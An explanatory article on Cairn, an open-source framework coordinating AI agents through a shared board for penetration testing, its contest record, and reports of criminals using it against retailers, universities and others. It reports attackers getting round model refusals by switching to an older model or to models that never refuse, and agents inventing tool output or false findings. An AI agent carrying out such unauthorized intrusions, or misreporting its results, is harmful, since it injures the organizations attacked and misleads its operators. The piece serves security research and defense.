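# Cairn, the Open-Source AI Penetration-Testing Framework Used in Real Attacks

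## What Cairn is and who published it

Cairn is an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. A person gives it a starting point and a goal in plain language, and the agents search for a way to reach the goal. Its developers first demonstrated it on penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Cairn became news in autumn 2026, when several security companies reported that attackers were using it against organizations without their permission.

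*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) gave the first public account on 22 September. Two months later, when *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) described a pattern, the known targets included retailers, semiconductor suppliers, human rights groups and universities. Cairn is one of several such programs in circulation. The FBI issued an advisory about another, Artex, in November, according to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026).

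### The basic ideas

A penetration test uses the same techniques as a criminal attack, and much of the same software, but is done with the target's permission. Cairn's developers publish a disclaimer that limits its use to authorized targets, but the program cannot enforce this. The software agency DEV.co notes in *Cairn*, an assessment written for prospective clients, that the program does not check whether a target is legitimate. The operator, the person who sets Cairn a goal and starts it, must make that judgment. One run toward one goal is an operation, and an operator may start several against the same organization.

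Security specialists often practice in capture-the-flag contests. The organizers hide a secret string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and whoever retrieves it scores. These contests suit automation because a program can confirm at once that it has found the flag. Real attacks seldom have a goal that is so easy to verify, though "gain control of this server" comes fairly close.

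An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions with software tools, reads the results and continues. The model itself only takes in and returns text. It can propose an action, such as scanning a server, but another program has to carry out each action, return the result to the model and keep a record. That program is called a framework, or a "harness" in some of the security reports, and Cairn is one. Cairn contains no language model, and its core engine has no security tools, according to DEV.co, so the operator has to supply both.

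Cairn reaches a model through the agents it runs, which its developers call workers. These are existing programs: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Pi. The operator chooses which model each program calls. DEV.co lists the three programs as though they were the models Cairn supports. Attackers have had no trouble connecting other models.

Mirko Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, describes a case from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One group of attackers ran 25 operations on a modified copy of Cairn. Thirteen used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. The attackers apparently switched to V4 Pro to retry targets they had failed to breach with Flash. Any success therefore depended on the framework,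 the model and the operator together, and Cairn's involvement alone doesn't show how far another framework would have got with the same model.

The distinction also matters for safeguards, because refusals come from the model. In the retail campaign that Sela investigated, the operator ran an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, in a separate framework called Hermes after newer models refused the requests. Unit 42 found that neither GLM nor the DeepSeek models refused.

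A zero-day is a software flaw that has no fix because the software's maintainers don't yet know about it. Attackers can do a lot without one, and the flaws in Unit 42's case were of familiar types, some of them long public. Amazon's investigators, however, reported that agents running on Cairn had found a new flaw in a medical imaging application. It is hard to prove that maintainers didn't know about a flaw, but Amazon expressed high confidence because it could find no fix, issue report, advisory or earlier mention in vulnerability databases. Greig, slightly more cautious, calls it an "apparent" zero-day.

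### Publisher, date and popularity

An account named oritera publishes Cairn on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. In the project's README, the text file shown on its front page, oritera links to a Discord server and an X account, le1xia0, but gives no personal name, company or country. oritera asks commercial users to "contact me" in the license notice but refers to "developers and contributors" in the disclaimer, so the project may have one owner and several contributors. The logo of Tencent, the Chinese technology company, at the top of the page links to a Tencent contest in which Cairn competed. Nothing in the README presents Cairn as a Tencent product.

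DEV.co dates the project to April 2026. SourcePulse's *Cairn*, an entry in a directory of open-source software, agrees, listing the project as one month old in late May. Tencent Cloud's *Tsec-Hackathon*, the organizer's collection of contest materials, places the contest in April too. According to oritera, the complete program first ran at four in the morning on the day of the contest, so publication and the first full run were within a few weeks of each other.

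Version 0.2.1 came out on 10 May. In June, oritera's setup instructions for *Cairn* still required Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. By August, they also described how to run the agents directly on the operator's machine, without that isolation.

GitHub users can star a project, which works roughly like a public bookmark. SourcePulse counted 1,212 stars for Cairn in late May, 714 of them from the previous 30 days, which implies about 500 at the end of April. DEV.co, whose data on the project run to 30 June, counted about 1,900 stars and 269 forks, which are copies that other users make under their own accounts, often to change the code. At least the first thousand stars came months before anyone reported an attack, so news of the attacks cannot explain them.

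Stars show how much attention Cairn has received, but they are a poor measure of its use. Anyone can download it without starring or forking the repository, and attackers have good reason to avoid both.

### License

oritera releases Cairn under version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPLv3). This license lets anyone run, copy and change the program. In return, people who distribute a changed version, or let others use one over a network, must offer those users the changed source code. Companies that want to avoid the obligation can ask oritera for a separate commercial license, and contributors agree that their code may go out under both.

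Cairn's README suggests that a company willing to share its changes can use the software without the separate commercial license. The README offers that license to those who want to work "without the AGPL-3.0 open-source obligations", and the AGPLv3 does not ban commercial use. However, the README also offers the AGPLv3 "for personal and educational use", which SourcePulse takes to mean that every commercial deployment needs the commercial license.

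None of this gives oritera much control over how criminals use Cairn. Anyone who has downloaded an open-source program has a full copy that the publisher cannot disable remotely. The attackers in Unit 42's case had added a pack of attack skills that the public version lacks.

### The stated purpose

oritera presents Cairn as "a general-purpose problem-solving engine" and penetration testing as merely the first field in which it has worked. The argument starts from an idea in computer science, the state space: all the situations that a problem can pass through, together with the steps that lead from one to another. A penetration tester knows the origin, which is the target, and the goal, for example control of a machine. The path between them is unknown. oritera argues that vulnerability research and mathematical proof have the same shape, and that one engine could therefore search in all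 of them. For this reason Cairn gives its agents no fixed roles. They post their findings to a shared board and work out the next step from what is already there.

Outside researchers mostly accept this description of the design. In *Inside Cairn*, a study for the security company NorForge, Snorre (2026) writes that the label "autonomous penetration testing engine" is not entirely accurate, because the program moves step by step toward whatever solution its operator defines. Eyal Sela, who led the retail investigation at Gambit Security, told Greig that Cairn has no internal structure specific to cybersecurity. He considers it more significant than Artex because a more generic tool is harder to predict.

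Cairn accepts any goal, but it may not be able to reach every one. The only result oritera reports in the README comes from the penetration-testing contest. The README mentions mathematical proof as a possible use but gives no example of a proof Cairn has found. So far, the claim of generality is only about how the program works internally.

### Other programs named Cairn

Many programmers have named projects Cairn, after the heaps of stones that mark paths. The one most likely to be confused with oritera's Cairn is CAIRN, in capitals, from Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes it as a toolkit that defenders can use to hunt, classify and track malware with AI built into it. Talos released it on 22 September 2026, the same day that Gambit published the first report of attacks with oritera's Cairn. Headlines do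 little to distinguish the two. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026), for example, covers the Talos toolkit.

Trailhead Security sells a commercial product, also called Cairn, that is closer in function. Its *Penetration Testing, Fully Automated* advertises the product as an "agentic security testing engine", with subscriptions from $299 a month. Other projects are unrelated to security. esharanade's *Cairn* runs coding agents in the background, and cairn-geocoder looks up places on a map.

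### The public reports of misuse

The numbers in these reports count different things. A breach is unauthorized access to an organization's systems or retrieval of its data, and an attempt alone is not a breach. In Unit 42's case, 25 operations against at least 19 organizations led to breaches at 10. The reports, all from 2026, appeared in this order:

- 22 September: Gambit Security describes a campaign for profit against online retailers, with Cairn as one of three frameworks.
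- 19 October: NorForge reports more than 20 openly accessible Cairn control panels that probably belong to attackers.
- 20 October: Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, writes of at least three threat actors.
- 12 November: Unit 42 reports operations against semiconductor, defense and civil society organizations.
- 17 November: Google reports Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies.
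- 20 November: Amazon reports attacks on universities in East Asia and the zero-day in medical imaging software.
- 24 November: Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that the US government has told its agencies to patch that flaw.

Amazon appears to be the fifth security company to document such misuse, after Gambit, NorForge, Unit 42 and Google, although Zeljka Zorz calls it the fourth. Unit 42 and Amazon both describe the activity they saw as China-nexus, meaning that investigators link it, with a stated level of confidence, to Chinese interests but not necessarily to the Chinese state. Unit 42 states moderate confidence.

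The project's public code and documentation are the best guide to how Cairn is meant to work, although oritera wrote them and presents the program favorably. The Tencent contest result comes from an outside organizer, but it was achieved under contest conditions.

Much of the detail about real attacks comes from the attackers' own servers. Gambit recovered one that the retail attacker had used to prepare and run the campaign. Amazon and NorForge found Cairn servers that attackers had left open to the internet, where investigators could read the operator's instructions and the agents' findings. These records are unusually detailed, but AI agents wrote much of them, and Sela concedes that an agent may record a success it did not have. His team checked a substantial part of the agents' claims against stolen data on the server and card-stealing code on the victims' websites, and found those claims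 accurate.

Exposed servers are also a biased sample because they come only from careless operators. Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on NorForge's panels, and notes that such actors presumably know how to secure a dashboard. Some of the open panels seemed to belong to legitimate testers, who were putting their own clients at risk. Sightings in actual intrusions, like Google's at the aerospace companies, don't depend on an attacker's carelessness. But investigators who find Cairn in a victim's network see only what it did there, not the operator's other targets or failed attempts elsewhere.

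## How Cairn coordinates its agents

### Searching without a map

In the README for *Cairn*, oritera calls penetration testing "a directed search through a near-infinite state space". A penetration tester looks for a path from a known starting point to a defined goal, as a route planner does, but without a map. There may be thousands of things to try at each point, and the tester learns where most of them lead only by trying them. Even with ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten actions, far too many to try one by one.

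The search therefore needs direction, which Cairn gets from a language model. Textbook search algorithms pick the next step with a formula, and some are certain to find a path if one exists. Cairn instead relies on the judgment of a model that has read all the findings so far. This lets it search when nobody can list the available steps in advance, but it is not guaranteed to find a path.

The framing also restricts which problems suit Cairn. oritera asks for "a clear success condition", so a worker must be able to tell when it has reached the goal. "Make this company safer" is too open-ended, so an operator would have to break it into goals that a worker can recognize as complete.

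### Facts, Intents and Hints

Workers keep track of the search on the shared board, which holds three kinds of entry. A Fact is "a confirmed, objective finding", such as which program a server runs. An Intent is a line of exploration that a worker has proposed but no worker has carried out yet. A Hint is advice that a human can add at any time. Workers see a Hint the next time they read the board, so it presumably doesn't interrupt a task in progress.

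The Facts and Intents form a graph. Each Fact is a point that the search has reached, and each Intent is a line leading from a Fact to somewhere unknown. The graph starts at the origin and grows toward the goal. It covers only the tiny part of the state space that workers have explored or plan to explore next.

Snorre found the same elements on the exposed servers that NorForge examined, so oritera's own account is not the only evidence for this design. Cairn's control panel displays the graph with the origin in cyan and the goal in red. Snorre reproduces a graph from an attack on a large US online retailer. It reaches a "goal met" entry, though Snorre adds that not all paths succeed.

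### The three tasks

Workers build the graph through three types of task. Any worker can do any of them.

In the first stage, Bootstrap, a worker receives the problem and tries to solve it outright, before there is any substantial graph. It returns a Fact and, if it has reached the goal, declares the operation complete. An easy problem can end here without further search.

In a Reason task, a worker reads the whole graph and considers whether the findings meet the goal and, if not, what to explore next. It can declare the operation complete, propose new Intents or do nothing. oritera doesn't explain when a worker should do nothing, but the obvious case is when the open Intents already cover every promising direction.

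In an Explore task, a worker claims one Intent, carries out the exploration and reports one Fact. Claiming the Intent presumably keeps other workers from starting on it. Since every exploration should produce a Fact, even a dead end should leave a record, which can save other workers from repeating it.

A worker on an Explore task cannot end the operation, even if it has just reached the goal. A separate Reason task must first evaluate the new Fact and determine that the goal has been met. This check is weaker than repeating the exploration, and the README describes no step in which another worker does that before the result goes on the board as "confirmed".

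### Server, dispatcher and workers

Cairn divides the work among a server, a dispatcher and workers. The server only stores the board and keeps the graph consistent. The dispatcher reads the graph, schedules tasks, and starts and stops the containers in which the workers run. Each worker receives a prompt and returns its result in a fixed format.

oritera writes that workers post their findings to the board, but also that only the dispatcher writes to it. The two statements fit together if the worker hands its result to the dispatcher, which then makes the entry. So although no AI agent manages the others, Cairn does have a center: an ordinary program that decides when each task runs.

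DEV.co sees the dispatcher as a possible bottleneck because it schedules tasks in a single thread, and it is unclear how an operator would spread a large deployment over many machines. The workers still run in parallel, and a language model usually takes much longer to complete a task than the dispatcher takes to schedule it, so single-threaded scheduling probably matters only with very many workers.

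Each operation, which oritera calls a project, gets its own container. All of its workers share that container, so they aren't isolated from one another. When the operator runs Cairn without containers, each operation gets its own working folder instead, and the agents have the operator's permissions on the machine.

An operation ends when a worker on a Bootstrap or Reason task declares it complete. Outside capture-the-flag contests, that decision may rest only on a language model's reading of the Facts. The README gives no rule for when Cairn should give up on a goal it cannot reach, so presumably the operator has to stop the run or let the money for the model run out.

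### One loop, many workers

oritera describes the workers' activity as an OODA loop, short for observe, orient, decide and act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed the idea to explain how fighter pilots and armies gain an advantage by responding faster than their opponents. In Cairn, observing means reading the full graph, and orienting means working out how things stand. The worker then decides on the next Intents and acts by exploring one.

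A single worker apparently doesn't have to complete this whole loop, because the Reason task covers the first three steps and the Explore task covers the fourth. One worker can propose an Intent, a second can carry it out, and a third can judge the result. DEV.co calls the workers "stateless", meaning that they carry nothing over between tasks, so whatever a later worker needs to know has to be on the board.

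The workers also don't message each other. They coordinate only through what they leave on the board, which oritera calls stigmergy. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build elaborate nests with no one directing them. Each termite responds to what others have built, and its own work prompts the next termite. Similarly, a new Fact on Cairn's board changes what the next worker finds there, and so what that worker is likely to propose.

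Tencent Cloud describes Cairn as a blackboard system combined with an "ant colony algorithm". The ant colony label fits only loosely. In ant colony algorithms, simulated ants leave trails that grow stronger when they lead to good solutions and fade when they don't. oritera mentions no such trails for Cairn, where a Fact is either on the board or absent.

### Where the blackboard comes from

The blackboard is much older than language models. JigJoy's *The Best Multi-Agent Architecture of 2026 Was Designed in 1975* traces it to Hearsay-II, a speech recognition system from Carnegie Mellon University. Hearsay-II consisted of separate programs, each specializing in one area, such as speech sounds, words or grammar. Whenever a program could contribute something, it wrote it on a shared board, where the others could build on it, until they had turned the sounds into a sentence.

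*An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) dates Hearsay-II to 1980 rather than 1975. Both dates have a basis, since the system ran in the 1970s and its developers published their best-known account of it in 1980.

A blackboard system can still have fixed roles, as Hearsay-II did with its specialist experts. Cairn combines the blackboard with interchangeable workers, which became practical only once a single model could handle almost any kind of finding. JigJoy, which makes software for coordinating agents, argues that the early blackboard systems died out because people had to program every expert by hand, and that language models have removed this obstacle.

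Edwards-Alexander, a chief technology officer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, saw language-model agents coordinate this way without anyone planning it. Ten engineers spent four days using AI agents to build a system that helps airlines recover from disruptions. The agents kept their work plans in the same repository as the code. Before long, one agent would mark a line of a plan as in progress, much as Cairn's workers claim Intents, and the others would leave that line alone. When the first agent finished, the others could read its notes and continue the work.

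The arrangement was fragile. The agents' frequent updates overloaded the system that tested the code, so the engineers had them share their work less often, and the agents no longer got steady news of each other's progress. Edwards-Alexander concludes that agents should communicate through a channel separate from the code, and doubts that he could reliably get the same behavior again by prompting. Cairn is designed with such a channel. The Thoughtworks case makes it plausible that this works, but it involved software development with ten engineers in the room, so it provides little evidence of how well agents would manage alone.

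### A worked example

Suppose a company uses a small program to add up its invoices, and the monthly total now comes out four cents too high. Programmers have made sixteen changes since the total was last right. The operator gives Cairn an origin, which consists of every version of the program, a one-line description of each change, the input data and the correct total. The goal is to identify the change that caused the error. "Version 8" below means the program after change 8.

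A Bootstrap worker runs the latest version and confirms the error, but can't find the cause. A Reason worker then proposes two Intents. One is to test version 8, which would rule out about half the changes. The other is to check the input data, in case the error comes from there instead of the program. Two workers explore these at the same time. Version 8 gives the correct total and the input data is correct, so one of changes 9 to 16 must have caused the error.

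An accountant then looks at the board and adds a Hint that an error of a few cents often comes from rounding. The next Reason worker reads the Hint, checks the descriptions of the remaining changes and finds that only change 11 touched the rounding. It proposes testing the versions just before and just after that change. Version 10 is right and version 11 is wrong, so a final Reason task marks the operation complete.

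| After this step | Facts | Open Intents | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | None |
| Bootstrap | Latest total 4 cents too high | None | None |
| Reason | Latest total 4 cents too high | Test version 8; check input data | None |
| Explore, two workers | Latest total 4 cents too high; version 8 right; input data sound | None | None |
| Human advice | Latest total 4 cents too high; version 8 right; input data sound | None | Look at rounding |
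| Reason | Latest total 4 cents too high; version 8 right; input data sound | Test version 10; test version 11 | Look at rounding |
| Explore, two workers | Latest total 4 cents too high; version 8 right; input data sound; version 10 right; version 11 wrong | None | Look at rounding |
| Reason | Operation complete: change 11 caused the error | None | Look at rounding |

The workers used the Hint to decide where to look and tests to check whether it was right. If the accountant had been wrong about rounding, versions 10 and 11 would have given the same result, and the search would have continued with fewer changes to check.

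A programmer could also have found the fault without Cairn by repeatedly halving the range, which means testing versions 8, 12, 10 and 11 one after another. The workers also needed four explorations, but ran them in two rounds of two. One of the four was unnecessary, because a correct total from version 8 already shows that the data are fine, but that test was still running when another worker checked the data. Working in parallel saved time here but didn't reduce the work, and Cairn also had to run the Bootstrap and Reason tasks. Halving is the better method for a problem this orderly, while Cairn makes more sense when the possibilities can't be put in a numbered list.

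If the worker testing version 8 had run the latest version by mistake, it would have reported that version 8 gave a wrong total. Later workers would then have searched changes 1 to 8, correctly found that versions 4, 6 and 7 gave the right total, and wrongly blamed change 8. The Hint might have helped them catch the mistake, since none of those changes involved rounding, but only if a worker had taken the mismatch as a reason to doubt a Fact that appeared on the board as confirmed.

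### Frameworks with fixed roles

Many other frameworks divide the work in advance. PentAGI, another open-source penetration-testing program, assigns jobs such as research and software development to specialized sub-agents. According to AppSec Santa, a website that compares security tools, PentAGI has four of them.

Help Net Security's *BlacksmithAI* describes a similar program, in which a lead agent talks to the user, breaks the task into smaller goals and delegates each one to a specialist with its own tools. One specialist, for example, does the initial research on the target. The developer, Yohannes Gebrekirstos, modeled the arrangement on human penetration-testing teams, in which each member contributes a particular expertise.

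oritera considers human teams a poor model. As Tencent Cloud summarizes the argument, predefined roles are a projection of human limitations. People specialize partly because each skill takes years to learn, whereas one language model can have a working knowledge of networks, databases and web applications at once. If the same model sits behind every specialist, the division may add little except a risk that a finding reaches the wrong one.

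There are other reasons to divide work, however. A specialist can work with shorter instructions and fewer tools, and one agent can watch the others full-time. The team that won the Tencent contest, in which Cairn came third, split its system into a Manager, a Solver and an Observer, which monitored the work without interfering. In the previous edition, in November 2025, a team of the same name came seventh with what Tencent Cloud calls a "hive mind". Models improved a good deal in the five months between the contests, so the better rank can't be attributed to the new roles, but fixed roles didn't prevent the team from winning.

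The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds, because a Cairn worker does have a role for the length of each task. A worker on a Reason task has a different job from one on an Explore task. But oritera has not divided the work by subject or stage.

### Likely gains and risks

oritera offers no test of Cairn with and without the board, or of the same model with and without fixed roles. Most of what one can say about the strengths and weaknesses of the design is therefore inference.

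The most plausible benefit of this design is adaptability. Workers create tasks from the current state of the graph, so one unexpected Fact can redirect the whole search the next time a worker reads the graph. A system with a fixed sequence of stages might have to finish a stage first or return to an earlier one. Parallel work should also help when there are several independent leads. DEV.co expects multiple agents to cover more ground than tools that work one step at a time, but it bases this assessment on reading about the project and reports no trial of its own.

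The board also leaves a readable record of what the workers have found and what they intend to do, which is available to operators and to investigators who come across an exposed server. Yet DEV.co warns that Cairn's behavior may be hard to audit, debug or reproduce. For example, the board shows that a worker proposed testing version 8, but it may not show why the model selected that over version 12, and a second run might take another route.

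False Facts are probably the most serious risk, because every worker builds on them. DEV.co notes that the documentation doesn't address hallucination, where a model states something untrue as though it were established, or prompt injection, where someone plants text that a model mistakes for instructions. One misled worker could mislead all the others through the shared board, even though they never exchange messages.

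The other likely drawback is wasted exploration. Two workers can pursue Intents that are worded differently but mean the same thing, and a model with poor judgment can keep proposing dead ends. Each Reason task also reads the full graph, so it uses more tokens as the search goes on. Long inputs can also make a model less reliable, a problem known as context rot. The winning team in the Tencent contest used three layers of compression to counter it. oritera describes no equivalent for Cairn, so a long operation with hundreds of Facts may strain the design more than a short one.

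It's unclear from the documentation how much these risks matter in practice, because it doesn't show how often a worker posts a false Fact or how many explorations lead nowhere. oritera's description of the architecture didn't change between the June and August copies of the README, which suggests that the design is settled. But the attackers' modified copy in Unit 42's case may have handled tasks, Facts or the end of an operation differently.

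## What the competition result shows

The best controlled evidence on Cairn comes from the second Tencent Cloud Hackathon, which Tencent's Yunding Lab hosted in April 2026. Cairn's team, Bytex, was the only team to solve all 54 problems, but it finished third. According to oritera's README for *Cairn*, 610 teams with 1,345 participants competed.

Tencent Cloud confirms the third-place finish and the only full solve, but doesn't give the number of problems. It counts more than 800 teams over the contest's two editions. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025) reports 238 teams in the first edition. Adding oritera's figure of 610 for the second gives 848, which is consistent with Tencent Cloud's count.

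### The problems

WgpSec, a Chinese security group, built a program called *tchkiller* for the same contest, with a separate mode for each of the four zones. The first zone contained web applications with common types of flaw. The second covered publicly known flaws, badly configured cloud services and weaknesses in AI infrastructure. The later zones required more than breaking into a single server. In the third, agents had to get through several layers of a network, and in the fourth they attacked a Windows domain, the system a company uses to manage its accounts and computers.

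WgpSec scheduled its program for about ten hours a day from 13 to 17 April, and the contest platform let each team run at most three targets at once. If the contest ran during those hours, each team had about 150 hours of target time, or just under three hours per problem.

Tencent Cloud says it strictly limited manual penetration, so the agents had to do the attacking. Cairn lets a human add Hints during a run, but oritera doesn't say whether Bytex used any, and Tencent Cloud doesn't say whether they would have broken the rule.

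### Why a team that solved everything came third

Neither Tencent Cloud nor oritera explains the ranking, and the public contest materials give no scoring formula. There are some clues, however.

The contest probably had a second stage. According to SourcePulse's summary of Tencent Cloud's materials, which seems to describe the first edition, the final score combined the online contest with an in-person presentation. The organizer also lists presentation slides for leading teams in the second edition, including Bytex. ara.so's *Cairn AI Automated Penetration Testing System* (2026), a third-party guide, puts Bytex fourth online, so a good presentation may have lifted the team to third. But the guide is weak evidence, because much of it consists of guesses about code that oritera had not yet released. Tencent Cloud also mentions correcting an error in an earlier ranking, so fourth place may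 have been a mistake.

If Bytex did come fourth online, the online score must have depended on more than the number of problems solved. Contests like this often award more points for early solutions or deduct points for using the organizer's hints. The first edition did offer hints. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of penetration-testing agents, describes an entry called CHYing in which one agent read them and advised the others. If early solutions earned more points, a slow team could solve everything and still finish behind faster teams that missed a few problems. This is a plausible explanation for Cairn's result, but nothing public confirms it.

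Cost may also have mattered. Tencent Cloud puts Bytex's cost at 7,692 yuan (about $1,100), or roughly $20 per problem. The prize for third place was 40,000 yuan.

### An untested system

According to oritera, the only source for these details, Bytex did its first full run at 4 a.m. on the day of the contest. oritera also says Bytex did no training or tuning, used no specialized tools, and gave its agents no library of security documents to search. If this is accurate, Bytex can't have spent weeks tuning Cairn to practice problems. Such tuning is a common reason contest results don't carry over to anything else.

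It also means that the security knowledge had to come from outside Cairn. Bytex did no training of its own, but the language model had already learned from a huge amount of text, including a lot about security. WgpSec built a searchable database of more than 500 known flaws so that it wouldn't have to rely on what its models had learned. Cairn solved every problem without such a database, so its model or models had presumably learned enough already or could work out the rest.

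A framework can't easily make up for information its model lacks. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports on PentestGPT v2, an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.1 in a public contest from May to August 2025. It broke into 10 of 13 new machines, for which no solutions were available, and placed in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. On the other three, it ran out of things to try. Its search method helped little when neither the model nor the retrieved documents covered the type of flaw involved.

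Cairn's workers are also capable on their own. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) points out that an ordinary coding agent can treat many web challenges as programming tasks by writing a script, running it, reading the output and improving the script. Developers of penetration-testing frameworks often work hard to build this same loop. Cairn gets it from Claude Code, Codex or Pi, even without the shared board.

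Other entries did well with very little framework. In the first edition, a team called Antix came fourth with what Tencent Cloud describes as 100 lines of code and no tuning. In the second, For Future came seventh after deliberately leaving out all security knowledge. The winners had seven models compete for the work, so they evidently thought the choice of model mattered. Neither oritera's README nor Tencent Cloud's summary of the entries names the model Cairn used in the competition.

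### How much luck and persistence can explain

A language model's results can vary between runs of the same task. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which each agent attempted the same attack 100 times. Success rates ranged from 25% to 85% across five models, so a single run can easily be misleading.

Solving 54 problems is much harder to explain by luck. An agent that solves each problem 95% of the time would have only about a 6% chance of solving all 54 with one try at each. Retries make this much more likely. If an agent succeeds in only half its tries, and each try is independent, it would solve any given problem within seven tries more than 99% of the time and have about a two-in-three chance of solving all 54.

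The competition result doesn't show how often Cairn fails before it succeeds. Failed attempts in a contest only use up time and money, but against a real organization each one also gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, compared ten professionals with several agents on a university network of about 8,000 hosts. This is a different kind of test from a competition because the network was not built for one, and the study did not include Cairn.

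The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked them to work for at least ten hours, starting with an ordinary student's access. The researchers ran their own framework, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours and counted only the first ten. ARTEMIS has a supervisor that creates sub-agents as needed and a separate module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Participants submitted real flaws rather than planted flags, and the researchers scored each valid one for technical difficulty and severity.

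Together, the ten professionals found 49 different flaws, with 3 to 13 valid findings each, and eight of them submitted nothing false. The best professional scored 111.4, helped by some research on the network before the official start. One version of ARTEMIS, which used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, came second with 95.2, and nine of its 11 submissions were valid. A version that used only OpenAI's GPT-5 came seventh, with six of its 11 submissions valid.

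These models all date from the spring and summer of 2025, so they were already old when the Tencent contest took place, and newer ones would probably score higher. The comparison between frameworks is more useful here, because Lin and colleagues ran five of them on the same model, GPT-5. They also ran two of the five on Cybench, a standard set of capture-the-flag problems.

| Framework, all with GPT-5 | Score on the live network | Cybench problems solved |
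|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex | 38.6 | Not run |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 45.9% |
| Incalmo | 0 | Not run |
| MAPTA | 0 | Not run |

On the live network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent with the same model. MAPTA scored nothing because the model refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early. On Cybench, ARTEMIS was less than three points ahead of CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. They had expected little difference there because ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep working in a large environment but doesn't add to its security knowledge.

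If the same holds for Cairn, a contest is a poor way to measure what the framework contributes. A shared board should help most when there are many leads to track, and a problem with one target and one flag has few. The third and fourth zones of the Tencent contest were probably a better test of the board, but there are no public figures comparing Cairn with other teams in each zone.

### What a flag takes care of

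Contest problems have two advantages over many real targets. A program can check the flag, and the organizers know that each problem has a solution, so it always makes sense to keep trying.

On the university network, agents had to decide when they were done, and most stopped far too soon. Codex finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept finding flaws throughout their time. Agents also reported flaws that weren't there. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes a related failure, "soliloquizing", in which an agent makes up the output of a tool it never ran. Counting solved problems can't detect this, because an agent may invent several results before finding a genuine flag.

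Cairn's workers could have posted many false Facts during the contest and still solved every challenge, as long as they kept searching whenever the platform rejected a flag. In an operation with no flag to check, a false Fact could lead Cairn to stop before it had achieved anything.

*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing evaluations for unclear methods, unrealistic targets and too much help for the agent. It objects in particular to making flags the goal, since a real attacker usually wants control of a system, and to using test servers that run only the vulnerable program.

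The Tencent contest does poorly on the first point, at least in its scoring. It does better on realism, because two of its zones involved whole networks. As for help, WgpSec wrote separate instructions for each zone, so entrants evidently knew in advance what kind of weakness to expect there, whereas an attacker facing an unfamiliar company has to find that out.

Luo and colleagues built 300 servers to avoid these faults. Each had one known flaw and either one or three programs with no known flaws. The agent received only the server's address and had to gain control. Success rates averaged about 39% with one extra program and 36% with three, so that simplification may not distort contest results much. However, their test stopped once the agent controlled one server, whereas the Tencent contest also covered movement through a network.

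They also kept the framework the same and changed the model. Across 19 models, success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3% and closely followed the models' scores on a general test of ability (correlations of 0.89 and 0.83). Lin and colleagues found that changing the framework while keeping the model the same also made a large difference. Cairn's contest result comes from one combination of framework and model, so it can't show how much either contributed.

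### The comparison that is missing

*Baselines Before Architecture* tests a framework's own contribution by whether it beats a plain coding agent with the same model and a comparable budget. For Cairn, that would mean giving Claude Code or Codex the same 54 problems, the same model and about $1,100 to spend. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or one of Cairn against any other framework on equal terms.

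The closest thing is a result in Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), which describes a different framework, where a manager directs specialized agents. On CyberGym, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce known software flaws, the framework solved 84.0% of 1,506 tasks with the model GLM-5.1. Tencent Xuanwu Lab notes that Zhipu, the model's developer, had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code. The 15-point gap suggests that a framework can substantially improve on a plain coding agent. But each company ran its own test, with its own product involved, and Tencent's framework has the kind of fixed roles that oritera rejects.

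Tencent Cloud publicly links to the full conversation logs of every team in the second contest and a breakdown of the models they used. Comparing Bytex with teams that ran the same model would be more informative, although those teams may also have differed in how much they spent and how often they retried.

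## Attacks on online retailers and the count of over 100 organizations

The first public evidence that criminals were using Cairn came from a server that Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered from the retail attacker. Sela and his team reconstructed the attacks from the server's contents and published an interim report while the campaign was still running. He describes a single operator, who wrote instructions in Chinese and wanted money, but this could have been one person or several sharing the same console.

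The evidence is very solid for attacks confirmed by stolen data or card-stealing code. For other breaches, Sela had only the agents' reports and logs. He accepted a report if the logs supported it, for example by showing a success response from the victim's server. That's reasonable, since the claims his team could check held up well. But a breach that ends in stolen cards leaves more evidence to check than one that ends in a login, so the claims he could verify may have been more reliable than the rest.

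### What the attacker took

The campaign goes back to July and has had hundreds of targets. Sela's most detailed figures cover 10 to 15 September, when the operator started 105 Cairn operations and compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees". He reports at least tens of other victims since July but gives no exact total.

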